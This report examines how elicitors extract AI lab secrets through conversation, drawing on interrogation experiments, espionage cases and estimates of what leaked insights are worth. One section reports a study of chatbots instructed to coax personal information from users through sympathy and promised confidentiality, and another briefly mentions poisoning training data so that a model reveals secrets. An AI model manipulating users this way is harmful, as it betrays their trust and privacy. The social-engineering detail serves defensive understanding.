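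Neequaye, Luke and Kollback (2024) point out in *Managing disclosure outcomes in intelligence interviews* that direct questions also drew out a fair amount of information on average in all the experiments Luke reviewed, and that complete silence was uncommon. So when the technique does better than direct questions, it is beating a method that already gets people to talk.

### What people think they gave away

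The effect on people's estimates of how much they revealed is more consistent than the effect on how much they actually reveal. The effect on estimates appeared even in the experiment with groups of three, where the two methods produced the same amount of information.

The experiment with the Norwegian officers shows how large the effect can be. Students interviewed by untrained officers overestimated how much they had revealed. On average, they thought they had revealed 7.3 new facts, but had revealed only 4.2. Students interviewed by officers trained in the Scharff technique were nearly right on average, estimating 5.4 when they had revealed 4.9. However, 35% of the Scharff group and 13% of the other group underestimated what they had revealed.

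Telling people the known facts seems to affect their estimates of how much they contributed more than it affects what they say. The more an officer told a student at the start, the more the student tended to underestimate his or her own contribution (a correlation of 0.42). But how much the officer told was almost unrelated to how much new information the student revealed (0.10).

An engineer who leaves a party thinking "he knew all that already" may therefore remember the conversation perfectly and still underestimate the value of what she told him. Her impression is weak evidence that he knew, because the tactic is meant to create it. Someone who spent the evening dodging blunt questions may make the opposite mistake and worry about having revealed facts that everyone already knew.

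Boasting about one's knowledge appears to be a poor way to seem knowledgeable. May and Granhag (2016), in *Using the Scharff-technique to elicit information*, compared two openings in two experiments with 60 participants each. The interviewer either announced that he already had most of the important information and then presented some of it, or presented the same facts without the announcement. Participants who heard no announcement thought the interviewer knew more, and they spent less effort looking for gaps in his knowledge. The announcement probably prompted people to check whether it was true. At a conference, a stranger who claims to have heard everything about a company's new model may be less effective than one who simply starts talking about it.

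The evidence that the technique hides the interviewer's aims is weaker. Participants in several experiments, and the students in Norway, said they found it harder to tell what a Scharff interviewer wanted. But when the students listed what they thought the officers were trying to find out, those who had met a trained officer guessed just as well as the others. Both groups were also equally willing to talk to the same officer again.

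The officers used what they learned from one student in the next interview. A trained officer therefore knew more by his second interview, and he seemed more knowledgeable to students he interviewed second than to those he interviewed first. An elicitor who talks to several employees of one company can likewise use what the first reveals to sound like an insider to the second.

### True claims and false ones

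The laboratory tactic closest to bracketing and the deliberate false statement is making a claim. For example, an interviewer who has heard that an attack will take place at either a railway station or a shopping centre says it will be at the station, then waits for the participant to respond. Researchers call it confirmation when the claim is right and the participant agrees, and disconfirmation when the claim is wrong and the participant rejects it.

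*On Eliciting Intelligence from Human Sources* (Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman, 2014) reports that, in the experiment with 119 participants, interviewers who made only correct claims obtained more new information than those who mixed correct and incorrect claims, and more than those who asked direct questions. In the experiment with 90 participants, May and colleagues tested correct and incorrect claims separately and found that correct claims hid the interviewer's aims better.

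This casts doubt on the official warnings about false statements. If there are only two possible places, a truthful "no" gives the interviewer as much information as a truthful "yes", so the difference must come from what people are willing to say. A wrong claim also shows that the interviewer doesn't know the whole story, which probably weakens the illusion that the rest of the technique depends on.

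The result doesn't show that false statements fail at conferences. An interviewer has to know the answers to make only correct claims, and the researchers could supply them. A real elicitor choosing between two equally likely answers will be wrong half the time, so he is in the same position as the interviewers who mixed correct and false claims. The Norwegian officers had to guess this way, and those who made more claims did not collect more new information.

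The participants also had no reason to care about the mistake, since an informant who corrects the police about a bomb plot only helps the police. So the experiments do not reproduce a researcher's urge to correct a mistake about her own subject.

Bracketing may avoid the first of these problems. An elicitor who doesn't know the true figure can still sound well informed by giving a range wide enough that it almost certainly contains the figure. This is a guess based on the results for claims, because none of these experiments tested a range. The wealth surveys described earlier are better evidence of how people respond to brackets.

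### Chocolate for a password

Happ, Melzer and Steffgen (2016), in *Trick with treat*, tested the pressure to return a favour, which quid pro quo relies on. Their experiment in Luxembourg used real secrets and a very small favour. Seven students stopped about 1,200 people and asked them to take a two-minute survey on computer security (Melzer and Steffgen, 2016, *Social Engineering by Chocolate*). One question was "What is your current password?" If people wouldn't answer, the students asked for a hint instead.

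Everyone received chocolates in Easter wrapping, some people at the start, others just before the password question, and a third group only at the end, when the chocolates could no longer affect the answers. The interviewers then explained the survey's real purpose and asked whether people had told the truth about their passwords. The percentages below cover the 724 people who said they had.

| When people received the chocolate | Gave a password | Gave only a hint | Gave either |
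|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | 29.8% | 53.3% | 83.1% |
| At the start | 39.9% | 47.7% | 87.6% |
| Just before the question | 47.9% | 40.3% | 88.2% |

Giving people chocolate just before asking for a password raised the share who revealed one by 18 percentage points. Giving it at the start raised the share by 10 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.072).

The last column hardly changes. More than four in five people gave at least a hint without receiving anything, so the chocolate mainly persuaded people who would have given a hint to give the whole password. If sharing information works like giving chocolate, an elicitor who confides that his own training run failed would have the most effect on an engineer who was already prepared to say something vague.

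Nobody tried the passwords, so the results depend on participants' own reports that they had told the truth. If the chocolate also made people less willing to admit to a lie, it would have inflated the effect. Happ and colleagues did not ask people whether they had felt obliged to return the favour, and the chocolate may just have put them in a good mood. The experiment is also quite different from quid pro quo between engineers, because the interviewers gave people chocolate rather than information. But it is one of the few tests in which strangers asked people for something they were actually supposed to keep secret.

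### Chatbots that ask personal questions

A more recent experiment replaced the human interviewer with a chatbot. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots with four sets of instructions. An ordinary chatbot was not told to collect personal information. A direct one asked openly for it at every turn. Another was supposed to do something useful, such as recommending books, before asking. The fourth, which the researchers called reciprocal, also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences, accepted the user's feelings and promised confidentiality.

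People revealed almost nothing personal to the ordinary chatbot. They revealed the most to the direct chatbot and the useful one, in about equal amounts. They revealed less to the reciprocal chatbot, but still much more than to the ordinary one. The claim in the paper's abstract that social strategies are the most effective is true only if one also counts how people felt about the conversation.

People thought the reciprocal chatbot posed less risk to their privacy than the direct and useful ones did, and they trusted it about as much as the ordinary chatbot. They also lied to it less. The researchers checked some answers against what participants had told the recruitment website and confirmed that 40 people had given false information. Of these, 33 had talked to the direct or useful chatbots and only four to the reciprocal one. The totals include false answers, so the direct chatbot's lead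 in usable information was smaller than its lead in the totals.

A few true answers from an unsuspecting person may be more useful to an elicitor than a longer list that includes made-up ones. The result resembles the findings on the Scharff technique, whose friendly approach affected people's impressions more reliably than it affected how much they revealed.

People were much more likely to give personal details in conversation than on a form. When the researchers used a form to ask for these details in return for a more personal chat, 24% of people gave any, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to one of the three prying chatbots. The models tested were freely available and are now well behind the best ones, and the larger ones seemed to collect more details.

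However, the secrets were mild. People most often revealed their age, hobbies and country, which they were free to share with anyone. The experiment did not test whether sympathy would lead an engineer to tell a chatbot something that belongs to her employer, such as details of the company's training data.

### Flattery and alcohol

Flattery is one of the best-known techniques on the official lists, but there is little controlled evidence for it. The closest evidence comes from the reciprocal chatbot, since accepting someone's feelings is a little like praising them. But the chatbot also followed other instructions, so the experiment cannot show which part mattered. A Scharff interviewer's friendly manner is also combined with other tactics, so its effect cannot be isolated either. A proper test would repeat one conversation with and without the compliment and count how often the compliment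 made people suspicious.

The evidence on alcohol is also thin, although DCSA warns about it. *Police–suspect interactions and confession rates* compares police interrogations of intoxicated and sober suspects, and links intoxication to how often they confessed. But the suspects were not randomly assigned to be drunk, and those arrested drunk may differ from the others in what they have done, how strong the evidence is and how often they have met the police before. A police interrogation is also very different from a social event, where a guest drinking wine has no reason to expect questions. To separate the effect of alcohol from the effect of the company, researchers would have to give some people alcohol and others a convincing placebo before the conversation.

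### From a role to a real job

The standard Scharff experiment probably exaggerates how much extra information the technique would obtain at a party, because the participant has to seem helpful or lose the help of the police. If the interviewer asks a direct question, the participant can seem helpful by repeating something the police already know, which does not count as new information. A Scharff interviewer has already told him those facts, so he has to offer others. An engineer at a party does not owe a stranger any information, so she can listen to everything he knows about her company and leave without adding to it.

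Other differences probably make people at a party easier to question than participants in an experiment. A participant knows that he is being interviewed and what the interview is about. He learned a few dozen facts that day and was told to be careful with them. An engineer knows thousands of things about her work, most of which nobody has marked as secret or safe to share, and she may not realise that the conversation calls for care.

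Neequaye and colleagues argue that people decide separately about each piece of information, weighing what they might gain by revealing it against what they might lose. They tested this with 300 participants and then with another 369, who could win or lose points by revealing facts about a criminal gang. People were more likely to reveal a fact when they expected to benefit from it. The evidence that they protect riskier facts more carefully was less clear, and individuals differed widely. If engineers decide in the same way, one who would never discuss her model's weights might still explain how often her team repeats its data, because she enjoys the conversation and sees no risk in answering.

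The attitude a researcher arrives with may matter more than the wording of the question. In *How intelligence interviewees mentally identify relevant information*, Neequaye and Lorson (2023) told some participants to be cooperative informants and others to be resistant ones. These instructions affected what participants revealed more than what they thought the interviewer wanted. Participants also tended to assume that the interviewer wanted complete details, even when the question was vague. Most researchers come to a poster session in a cooperative mood, and if they make the same assumption, "How's the training going?" could get a longer answer than the question requires.

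An engineer who says too much might also lose her job, whereas a participant might lose only a small bonus. The greater risk should make the engineer more careful, provided she recognises it while she is talking. Several techniques on the official lists depend on the target having pride in her work, colleagues to credit or a reputation to defend, and a participant discussing an invented plot has none of these.

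People's tendency to underestimate how much they gave away seems the effect most likely to carry over to conferences and social events. It requires only that the target overestimate what the other person knows, which is easy in a field where rumours travel quickly and many are true. It is less certain that the techniques would draw out extra information, because experienced officers did not reliably obtain it even from students in a laboratory.

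A closer test would use engineers at a real conference. Their employers could give each of them a few harmless invented facts to protect, and a trained stranger could then try to learn these facts in conversation. The engineers would have to agree to this beforehand without knowing who the stranger was, which would probably make them more careful than other attendees.

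## What can an outsider learn about an AI model from conversation?

In conversation, an elicitor can learn only what an engineer can put into words. Some ideas that improve AI models fit into a sentence, but the engineer could not explain others in a week at a whiteboard.

In their RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give examples of insights about pretraining, post-training and running a finished model. All of these insights are now public, so readers can easily imagine what a leak would have sounded like before publication.

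One example from training is DeepMind's 2022 finding that a developer who gets more compute (the calculation that goes into training) should increase model size and training text at the same rate. Developers had been increasing model size much faster. The finding takes about two seconds to say, as "Grow the data as fast as the model." *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this change could account for a 3.7-fold saving in compute by 2023, assuming that developers had been following the older advice to favor model size.

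Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an example from post-training. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answer they will prefer and uses its predictions as rewards for the main model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a rival that learned this method before publication could have improved every later model. The rival would still have had to collect the comparisons and get the training to run stably.

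The shortest insight about running a model is probably "Let's think step by step". Researchers found in 2022 that adding this phrase to a question could make some models reason better, so someone who hears the phrase has the whole insight. A visitor to a poster could also grasp in a minute that FlashAttention rearranges a calculation so that the chip spends less time moving data in and out of memory. But the time saved comes from carefully written chip code, which the visitor would have to write himself.

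### What makes an insight easy to leak?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list six properties of an insight. Size, access, medium and observability affect how easily it gets out, and transferability and shelf life affect how valuable it is to whoever gets it. The engineer who told a stranger that her company makes six passes over its mathematics data can serve as a test case.

Her secret is a single number, so its size doesn't protect it. Many people probably have access to it, since everyone who prepares the training data would know it and the people who book the chips might too. Several people know the number by heart, and an elicitor needs only one of them to reveal it.

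Observability is how much an outsider can learn from the product itself. Nobody can tell by using a model how many times it was trained on its mathematics data, so a rival has few ways to find out besides asking. By contrast, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the concept of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as an example of something outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. Once such a model is on sale, rivals don't need to ask whether the idea works.

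The number six looks weaker on transferability, because the right number of passes probably depends on how much mathematics text a company has and how good it is. A rival with ten times as much text might want fewer passes. The discovery that repetition helps at all would transfer better than the number. Shelf life is the time until better methods replace the insight or somebody else finds it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think this ranges from weeks to years, and a rival that ran its own repetition experiments might find the insight in only weeks.

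### What did RAND's experts judge?

The RAND team held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and ten more contributed separately. They judged which attacks would be feasible for each of five kinds of adversary, from an amateur with $1,000 and a few days to a state operation with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion.

The resulting catalogue has 44 attack vectors, or ways of getting at an insight, 38 of which RAND had already listed in an earlier report on protecting model weights. "Elicitation of insights" is one of the six new ones. Four of the other new vectors also depend on what people can see, hear or remember: reading a screen over someone's shoulder, watching or listening from outside a building, hiding devices inside it, and learning from former employees. The last is poisoning training data so that a model later reveals secrets.

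The experts rated human intelligence threats, a group that includes bribery, seduction and elicitation, as highly feasible for adversaries at every level. The report does not rate elicitation separately. Its description of elicitation draws on a DCSA training leaflet, and elicitation is the only one of the six new vectors for which the report gives no real example, so the rating of elicitation is based only on expert opinion.

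The panel included three specialists in human intelligence attacks but only one in AI research, so it was better qualified to judge whether a stranger could get an engineer to talk than what a rival could do with her answer.

### What fits into a conversation?

The remarks below are invented, but each is short enough for a noisy party.

| What slips out | Example | What a rival gains |
|---|---|---|
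| A method works | "Scoring the steps fixed it" | Confidence to pay for a large test |
| An approach failed | "We wasted the spring on video" | One experiment it can skip |
| A ratio or setting | "Six passes on the maths" | A starting point for its own tests |
| A data source | "Half of it's old exam papers" | An idea of what to collect or license |
| A schedule | "Nobody's taking leave in March" | Time to prepare its own launch |

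Learning that a method worked is usually worth more to a rival than learning that one failed. Suppose a rival has ten possible fixes for a problem, knows that exactly one works, and must spend $5 million to test each. Testing them in random order would take 5.5 tests on average and cost $27.5 million. If an engineer mentions which fix worked, the rival needs only one test to confirm it and saves $22.5 million on average. If she mentions one that failed, nine remain, the average falls to five tests, and the rival saves $2.5 million. But she may be more willing to mention the failure, because it feels more like complaining than revealing a secret.

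Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a wartime example in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it could be used in a nuclear reactor. Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. The next year Walther Bothe made the same measurement in Germany, but he got it wrong and had no other result to check it against, so the German project turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner thinks this mistake doomed the German bomb. Even if other causes mattered more, one sentence from Fermi about his result might have led Bothe to repeat the measurement.

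Other things are too long or too hard to explain in conversation. Nobody can recite a model's weights. An engineer can say what her training software does, but she can't repeat all its code from memory when it runs to tens of thousands of lines, as some of these systems do. She also has skills she couldn't fully explain, such as knowing from the wobble in a graph that a training run is about to go wrong. A rival that wants those skills has to hire her or let its own engineers learn from failed runs.

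### How do harmless fragments combine?

An engineer who would never reveal the size of her company's model may not mind saying how long it took to train. With enough facts of that sort, an elicitor can calculate the size. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, so

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The compute is also the number of chips, times the training time, times the speed of each chip.

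The elicitor in the bracketing example learned from three employees that a company had used between 21.25 and 25 trillion tokens. A man who works on data centres tells her that all 20,000 chips in the new building were in use for the whole training run. At another party, somebody complains that he hardly saw his girlfriend for the three months her team was training the model. The manufacturer's brochure gives the chip's top speed, and the elicitor assumes that the company got about 40% of that from each chip, or 400 trillion operations a second.

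Over 90 days, 20,000 such chips perform about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Dividing that by six and by the number of tokens gives between 415 and 490 billion parameters. Five people, including one who doesn't work there, helped her reach this answer, and none of them mentioned the model's size.

The estimate is only as accurate as its inputs. If the chips actually ran at 30% of their top speed, the model would be a quarter smaller than she estimated. If the model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, her figure counts only the parameters in use at one time, and the total could be several times larger.

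Companies can make this harder by limiting what each employee knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, as an example, a researcher who chooses training data and needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on that data. The recipe's owners give her a summary that leaves out the recipe, so an elicitor who befriended her could get only the summary. But the calculation above would still work, because it needs only one fact from each person, and chip counts and working hours are hard to hide from people who deal with them every day.

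### The rumours about GPT-4

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, design and training data out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. In June the programmer George Hotz said on the podcast Latent Space that GPT-4 was a mixture of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each. Soumith Chintala of Meta, a co-creator of the widely used AI software PyTorch, wrote on Twitter that he might have heard the same. He guessed that people were passing such information around without wanting to say it out loud.

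The newsletter SemiAnalysis published a much fuller account in July. It described a model with sixteen experts of about 111 billion parameters each, trained on about 13 trillion tokens, with two passes over the text and four over the code.

Hotz's eight experts of 220 billion parameters each total 1.76 trillion, and SemiAnalysis's sixteen of 111 billion total 1.78 trillion. The two accounts almost agree on the total but differ by a factor of two on the number of experts. Perhaps the total was circulating and people filled in the rest differently, or perhaps SemiAnalysis had better information. Chintala's remark adds less support than it seems to, because he and Hotz may have heard the rumour from the same person.

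In March 2024, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI uses, lent some support to the rumoured figure by telling an audience that OpenAI's most advanced model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. Nvidia's slides called a model of that size "GPT-MoE-1.8T", where MoE stands for mixture of experts. Nvidia was well placed to know the real figure, although it could have been using the rumoured one as a convenient example. Huang's remark did not confirm the number of experts or the number of passes over the data.

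The public accounts do not establish how the information first got out, so this is not a known case of elicitation. It does show that a model's design can spread by word of mouth.

Rivals could have made some use of the information, but probably not much. Google researchers had published the mixture-of-experts design in 2017, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated that it roughly halves the compute needed. The new information was that OpenAI apparently used it for its best model, which might have persuaded a hesitant competitor to try it. In December 2023 the French company Mistral released a model with eight experts, but its engineers could have got the idea from the published papers. The number of training passes over text and code was less widely known, and might have saved a rival a few experiments if they believed the figure.

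### What is a six-month lead worth?

Researchers often measure progress in methods by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found, from more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a company whose methods are *t* months behind a rival's needs 2^(*t*/8) times as much compute to match the rival's performance.

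If the compute needed to match a given model halves every eight months, a six-month lead reduces it by a factor of 2^(6/8), or about 1.7. When the leader spends $100 million on compute for a new model, the rival has to spend about $170 million to match it. The study's margin of error, a halving every five to 14 months, puts the factor between 1.3 and 2.3.

Those data end before the first reasoning models, and newer estimates vary enormously, partly because they measure different things. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* holds the data and the model's size fixed, so it leaves out any gain from better data. *The Price of Progress* (2025) bases its estimate on the falling price of using open models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of ability using their scores on 38 tests. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might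 Actually be 60× per Year* follows the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute, so it measures how fast others catch up with a leader.

Anson Ho, who was lead author on two of these studies, made the broadest recent guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). He puts the gain at around tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold, and admits that he might give a different answer on another day.

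| Estimate | Yearly saving in compute | Value of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, models of 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.7× |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues, single scale of ability | 6× (1× to 50×) | 2.4× (1× to 7×) |
| Epoch AI | 10× (2× to 50×) | 3.2× (1.4× to 7×) |
| MIRI | 60× | 7.7× |

The last column covers six months, so each value is the square root of the annual value before it. By Epoch AI's figure, the rival would need about $320 million to match the leader's $100 million.

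All these figures are for the value of everything a company has learned in six months, and a single remark at a party carries a small part of that. When Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without particular improvements, most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate savings predicted a factor of 21.7, but together they saved only a factor of 7.9. An elicitor who collects five secrets therefore can't multiply their separate values to work out what they are worth together.

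Epoch AI also suspects that much of the progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms. If so, a rival can close less of the gap through conversation than the table suggests. An engineer might mention in passing that her team has someone write new physics problems every day, but a rival would still have to pay for problems of its own.

### "Any SF party"

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that AI companies protected their secrets so poorly that a spy could "just go to any SF party or look through the office windows" to get them. He estimated that stealing the secrets would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger.

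Aschenbrenner had worked among the people he was describing, which gives his claim some weight, but he names no secret that anyone learned at a party. His comparison with trading firms also complicates the claim. Several people at these firms had told him they could give a competitor enough information in an hour's conversation to wipe out their firm's advantage. Yet the firms keep their secrets, and Aschenbrenner takes this as proof that AI companies could too. It also means that people don't necessarily reveal a secret just because it would be easy to tell.

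The tenfold figure depends on how long a lead the secrets protect. Aschenbrenner assumed that methods improve about 3.2-fold a year, so a tenfold advantage equals two years of progress. He expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their methods secret. In late 2025, however, the ten best models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* were within about 0.2 points of one another on a scale where the best score rises by 0.55 a year, a gap of about four months. At Aschenbrenner's rate, that equals about 1.5 times the compute. The models came from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, so the comparison provides little evidence about the gap with China, which was his main concern.

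A small gap might mean that rivals discover the same things independently, in which case a leak matters less. It could equally mean that people are sharing secrets at social events. MIRI's fast catch-up rate is ambiguous in the same way, since followers may be inventing, reading, copying or listening. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, seemed to catch up with OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, using less compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit this partly to DeepSeek's own innovations. OpenAI had also shown that such a model was possible by selling one.

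If a rival would have found an insight in four months anyway, hearing it at a party saves four months at most, and may save nothing. For example, if the rival's next big training run starts in June, it makes little difference whether its engineers learn a trick in January or work it out in May. An insight is worth more when a run is about to start, or when many later ideas build on it, as they do on the transformer. Aschenbrenner adds that even a short lead matters if the leader needs the time to make a powerful system safe.

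A rival also needs chips and skilled people to use what it hears. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an older design to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a higher one. The same idea can therefore be worth much more to a company with a large budget. This makes leaks to start-ups and hobbyists less worrying than leaks to another leading laboratory, which already has the chips and the engineers. However, post-training methods and tricks for running models take few resources to apply, so a small team could use them on a model that anyone can download. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone who can't use an insight can still sell it.

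Aschenbrenner guesses that only dozens of people at a company need to know how a given breakthrough works in detail, while a larger number know the basic idea. A stranger at a party is more likely to meet someone from the larger group. He might learn, for example, that a rival's model learned from its own corrected mistakes, but not how its engineers got that to work.

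## Who elicits at conferences and parties, and how often?

Nobody knows how many of the strangers at a conference party are elicitors. The closest count comes from American companies with access to classified information, whose staff must report suspicious contacts. In fiscal year 2019, 9% of these reports concerned contacts at conferences, conventions and trade shows (DCSA, 2021).

The 9% is a share of reports, so it doesn't give the chance that someone at a conference will meet an elicitor. To work that out, DCSA would need to know how many conversations people had at these events and how many were elicitation. The 9% may also include open requests for controlled information, since DCSA warns about direct questions as well as casual conversation.

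DCSA lists intelligence officers, commercial rivals, start-ups, opportunists and organised criminals among those who collect information at such events. They may pose as customers, exhibitors or scientists, or claim to represent a different country.

### What the 9% includes and omits

Some of the people in the reports were probably just curious. FISWG's *Suspicious Contacts* tells defence contractors to report any attempt, by a person of any nationality, to get unauthorised access to classified information or to compromise an employee. A nervous radar engineer could easily apply that to a student who asks a lot of questions. According to DVIDS, the US military's news service, DCSA received more than 32,000 reports in one year and considered 3,000 to 4,000 of them serious, or about one in ten.

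If conferences still accounted for 9% of reports, they would have produced about 2,900 that year. If those were serious as often as the rest, 270 to 360 would be serious, among more than 10,000 companies. Both assumptions are guesses, but they suggest that contractors report hundreds of serious approaches at conferences each year.

The larger problem is that people can report only what they notice, and they may mistake innocent questions for elicitation. The true share of approaches made at conferences could therefore be well above or below the reported 9%. Suppose people notice half of all approaches by email, telephone and other routes, but only one in ten at conferences, where a good elicitor sounds like everyone else. Every 100 reports would then represent 90 approaches at conferences and 182 elsewhere, so conferences would account for a third of all approaches. If people instead noticed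 approaches equally well everywhere, but half of the conference reports were about innocent questions, the true share would be less than 5%.

It also leaves out companies without access to classified information. An engineer who trains chatbots and has no security clearance doesn't have to report a strange conversation to DCSA, and her employer may have nobody who collects such reports.

The figure is also seven years old. In January 2026, DCSA (2026) announced a newer report on the same industry. The most common method in that report was sending in résumés. Foreign collectors also exploited expert consultations, in which a company or investor pays a specialist to answer questions. The announcement describes a shift towards methods that rely on people rather than purely technical attacks, but that shift could happen without any change in what happens at conferences.

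### A lecture in Nanjing

Court cases contain more detail than the reports, but only about people who were caught. In 2017, an engineer at GE Aviation in Ohio received a LinkedIn message inviting him to give a talk at a university in Nanjing. According to SpyCast (2026), which interviewed one of the FBI agents on the case, the engineer went that summer and spoke about aviation technology. Yanjun Xu, whom he met there, paid his travel expenses and a small stipend.

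Xu was a deputy division director at China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. The Department of Justice says he had been targeting leading aviation companies since at least December 2013, using aliases, front companies and universities. He was interested in GE's composite engine fan, which, according to NBC Boston, no other company had managed to copy.

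An invitation to lecture combines several of the elicitation techniques on the official lists. It flatters the specialist, puts him in the role of a teacher and gives strangers a good reason to ask him technical questions. A stipend may also make him feel he owes his hosts a useful answer. An ordinary academic visit has the same effects.

Xu later asked the engineer for technical specifications and then, as Alston Privacy describes, asked him to bring his work computer to a meeting. By then Xu was no longer hiding his interest in specific information, so this part of the case was attempted recruitment and theft rather than elicitation.

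By then the engineer was also dealing with the FBI. Officials had found him carrying thousands of dollars in cash on his way home from China, and he agreed to cooperate. According to Alston Privacy, the FBI took over his identity and lured Xu to Belgium, where police arrested Xu in 2018. The government did not charge the engineer.

A jury convicted Xu in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence in 2024 (*United States v. Xu*, Davis, 2024). The United States released him later that year in a prisoner exchange with China.

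The verdict against Xu establishes that an intelligence officer used speaking invitations to meet engineers, and that he had been pursuing aviation companies for more than three years before this engineer's trip. Because all four counts were for conspiracy or attempt, the verdict doesn't establish that GE lost anything through the lecture, or what the engineer said when the audience asked questions. The cash Xu paid the engineer exposed the trip, which might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

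### A nod in Beijing

Peter Lee, a physicist at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, visited China in the winter of 1984–85. On 9 January, a Chinese weapons scientist, Chen Nengkuan, came to see him in a Beijing hotel room. Lee later told the FBI that Chen said he had some classified questions, and that Lee could answer them just by nodding or shaking his head. Chen then drew a hohlraum, a small hollow container used in laser fusion experiments.

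Chen's method resembles the claims in the Scharff experiments. It also resembles bracketing, because someone who only nods can tell himself that he never said anything. But Chen did not hide what he wanted, and Lee knew that the answers were classified, so the conversation in the hotel room does not meet the definition of elicitation. The technique would work just as well on someone who had not been warned.

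Lee's visit to China in May 1997 was closer to a normal professional occasion. He was working for TRW, a defence contractor, and gave a two-hour lecture in Beijing to an audience that included nuclear weapons experts. According to the press report *Reports Show Scientist Gave U.S. Radar Secrets to China*, he revealed technology for tracking submarines with satellite radar images, which had been in development for two decades.

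Many scientists would recognise Lee's reasons. AP's *Physicist Sent to Halfway House* (1998) reports that he told the FBI he wanted to help the Chinese scientists and improve his reputation in China.

The hotel conversation came out nearly 13 years later. By 1997 the FBI was investigating Lee. *An Earlier China Spy Case Points Up Post-Cold War Ambiguities* describes how agents followed him in China, tapped his telephones in California and secretly searched his computers. He confessed in October 1997 and pleaded guilty that December to disclosing the laser information and to making a false statement about the 1997 trip. His sentence was a year in a halfway house, a $20,000 fine and 3,000 hours of community service.

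How much harm Lee did is uncertain. Thomas Cook, a Los Alamos weapons specialist who had helped question Lee, gave the Senate his assessment in *Testimony of Thomas L. Cook* (2000). Cook described a secret document that Lee admitted passing on, which explained how to interpret temperature measurements from inside a hollow cavity. A country that tests nuclear weapons needs such measurements to improve its designs. But Cook could not say for certain that Lee had passed on any other specific secrets. Some of Lee's work would no longer have been classified under rules adopted after 1993, which led some people in California to see the case as "no harm, no foul". The prosecutor replied that the science was secret when Lee discussed it, and that individual scientists could not decide for themselves that it wasn't.

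Seven prominent Chinese scientists wrote a letter saying that Lee had not discussed classified information. The Los Angeles Times' *Chinese Scientists Defend Southland Spy* describes the letter as apparently orchestrated by the Chinese government. Prosecutors in Los Angeles wanted to charge Lee with espionage over the radar lecture, but the Navy would not allow testimony about the technology in open court, and the Justice Department in Washington had doubts. Specter (2001), the senator who led an inquiry into the handling of this case and another, recorded that the members of his subcommittee could not reach bipartisan agreement.

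Xu's engineer and Lee were both guests who had travelled to give talks, and neither case involved a stranger at a bar. The evidence in both cases came from searches, surveillance and confessions. An elicitor who asked one good question at a party and never got in touch again would leave investigators much less evidence.

### Rivals, recruiters and investors

Many companies employ people or hire consultants to study their competitors. Much of this work, known as competitive intelligence, consists of reading patents, job advertisements and company accounts, but some involves going to trade shows and talking to people.

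The profession's main association, SCIP, publishes an ethics code. Members must obey the law and, before any interview, disclose all relevant information, including their identity and organisation. A consultant who falsely told an engineer at a party that he ran a small start-up would clearly break this rule. It is less clear whether he would break it if he gave his real name and employer and then complained about his mathematics data. He might say that a chat over drinks isn't an interview, or that his interest in one particular number wasn't relevant information. The code also applies only to members, and a rival's own engineers are unlikely to have joined SCIP.

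Recruiters routinely ask people what they do at work, so they hardly need a pretext. A recruiter who speaks to ten people from the same company can learn which teams are growing and which projects have stalled, even if he really is trying to fill a job. Similarly, an investor considering a start-up can ask its founder how her method compares with that of the company she just left, and he may have a stake in a third company that would want this information.

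An American insider-trading case shows how much an investor can learn this way. Walter Shimoon worked for Flextronics, an Apple supplier, and earned extra money from an "expert network", a firm that arranges for investors to talk to people in an industry. In an October 2009 phone call, he described the cameras in the next iPhone and mentioned a secret Apple product called K48, adding that people at Apple could be fired for saying the name. Apple announced the product as the iPad three months later. The other person on the call was cooperating with the FBI, which had a recording of it, and Shimoon pleaded guilty in 2011.

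Shimoon knew he was selling confidential information, so this wasn't elicitation either. But an elicitor could use the same kind of call to move from broad questions to specific ones, and the consultant's fee would make it awkward to stop answering. This may be partly why DCSA now warns about expert consultations.

### AI companies up to December 2026

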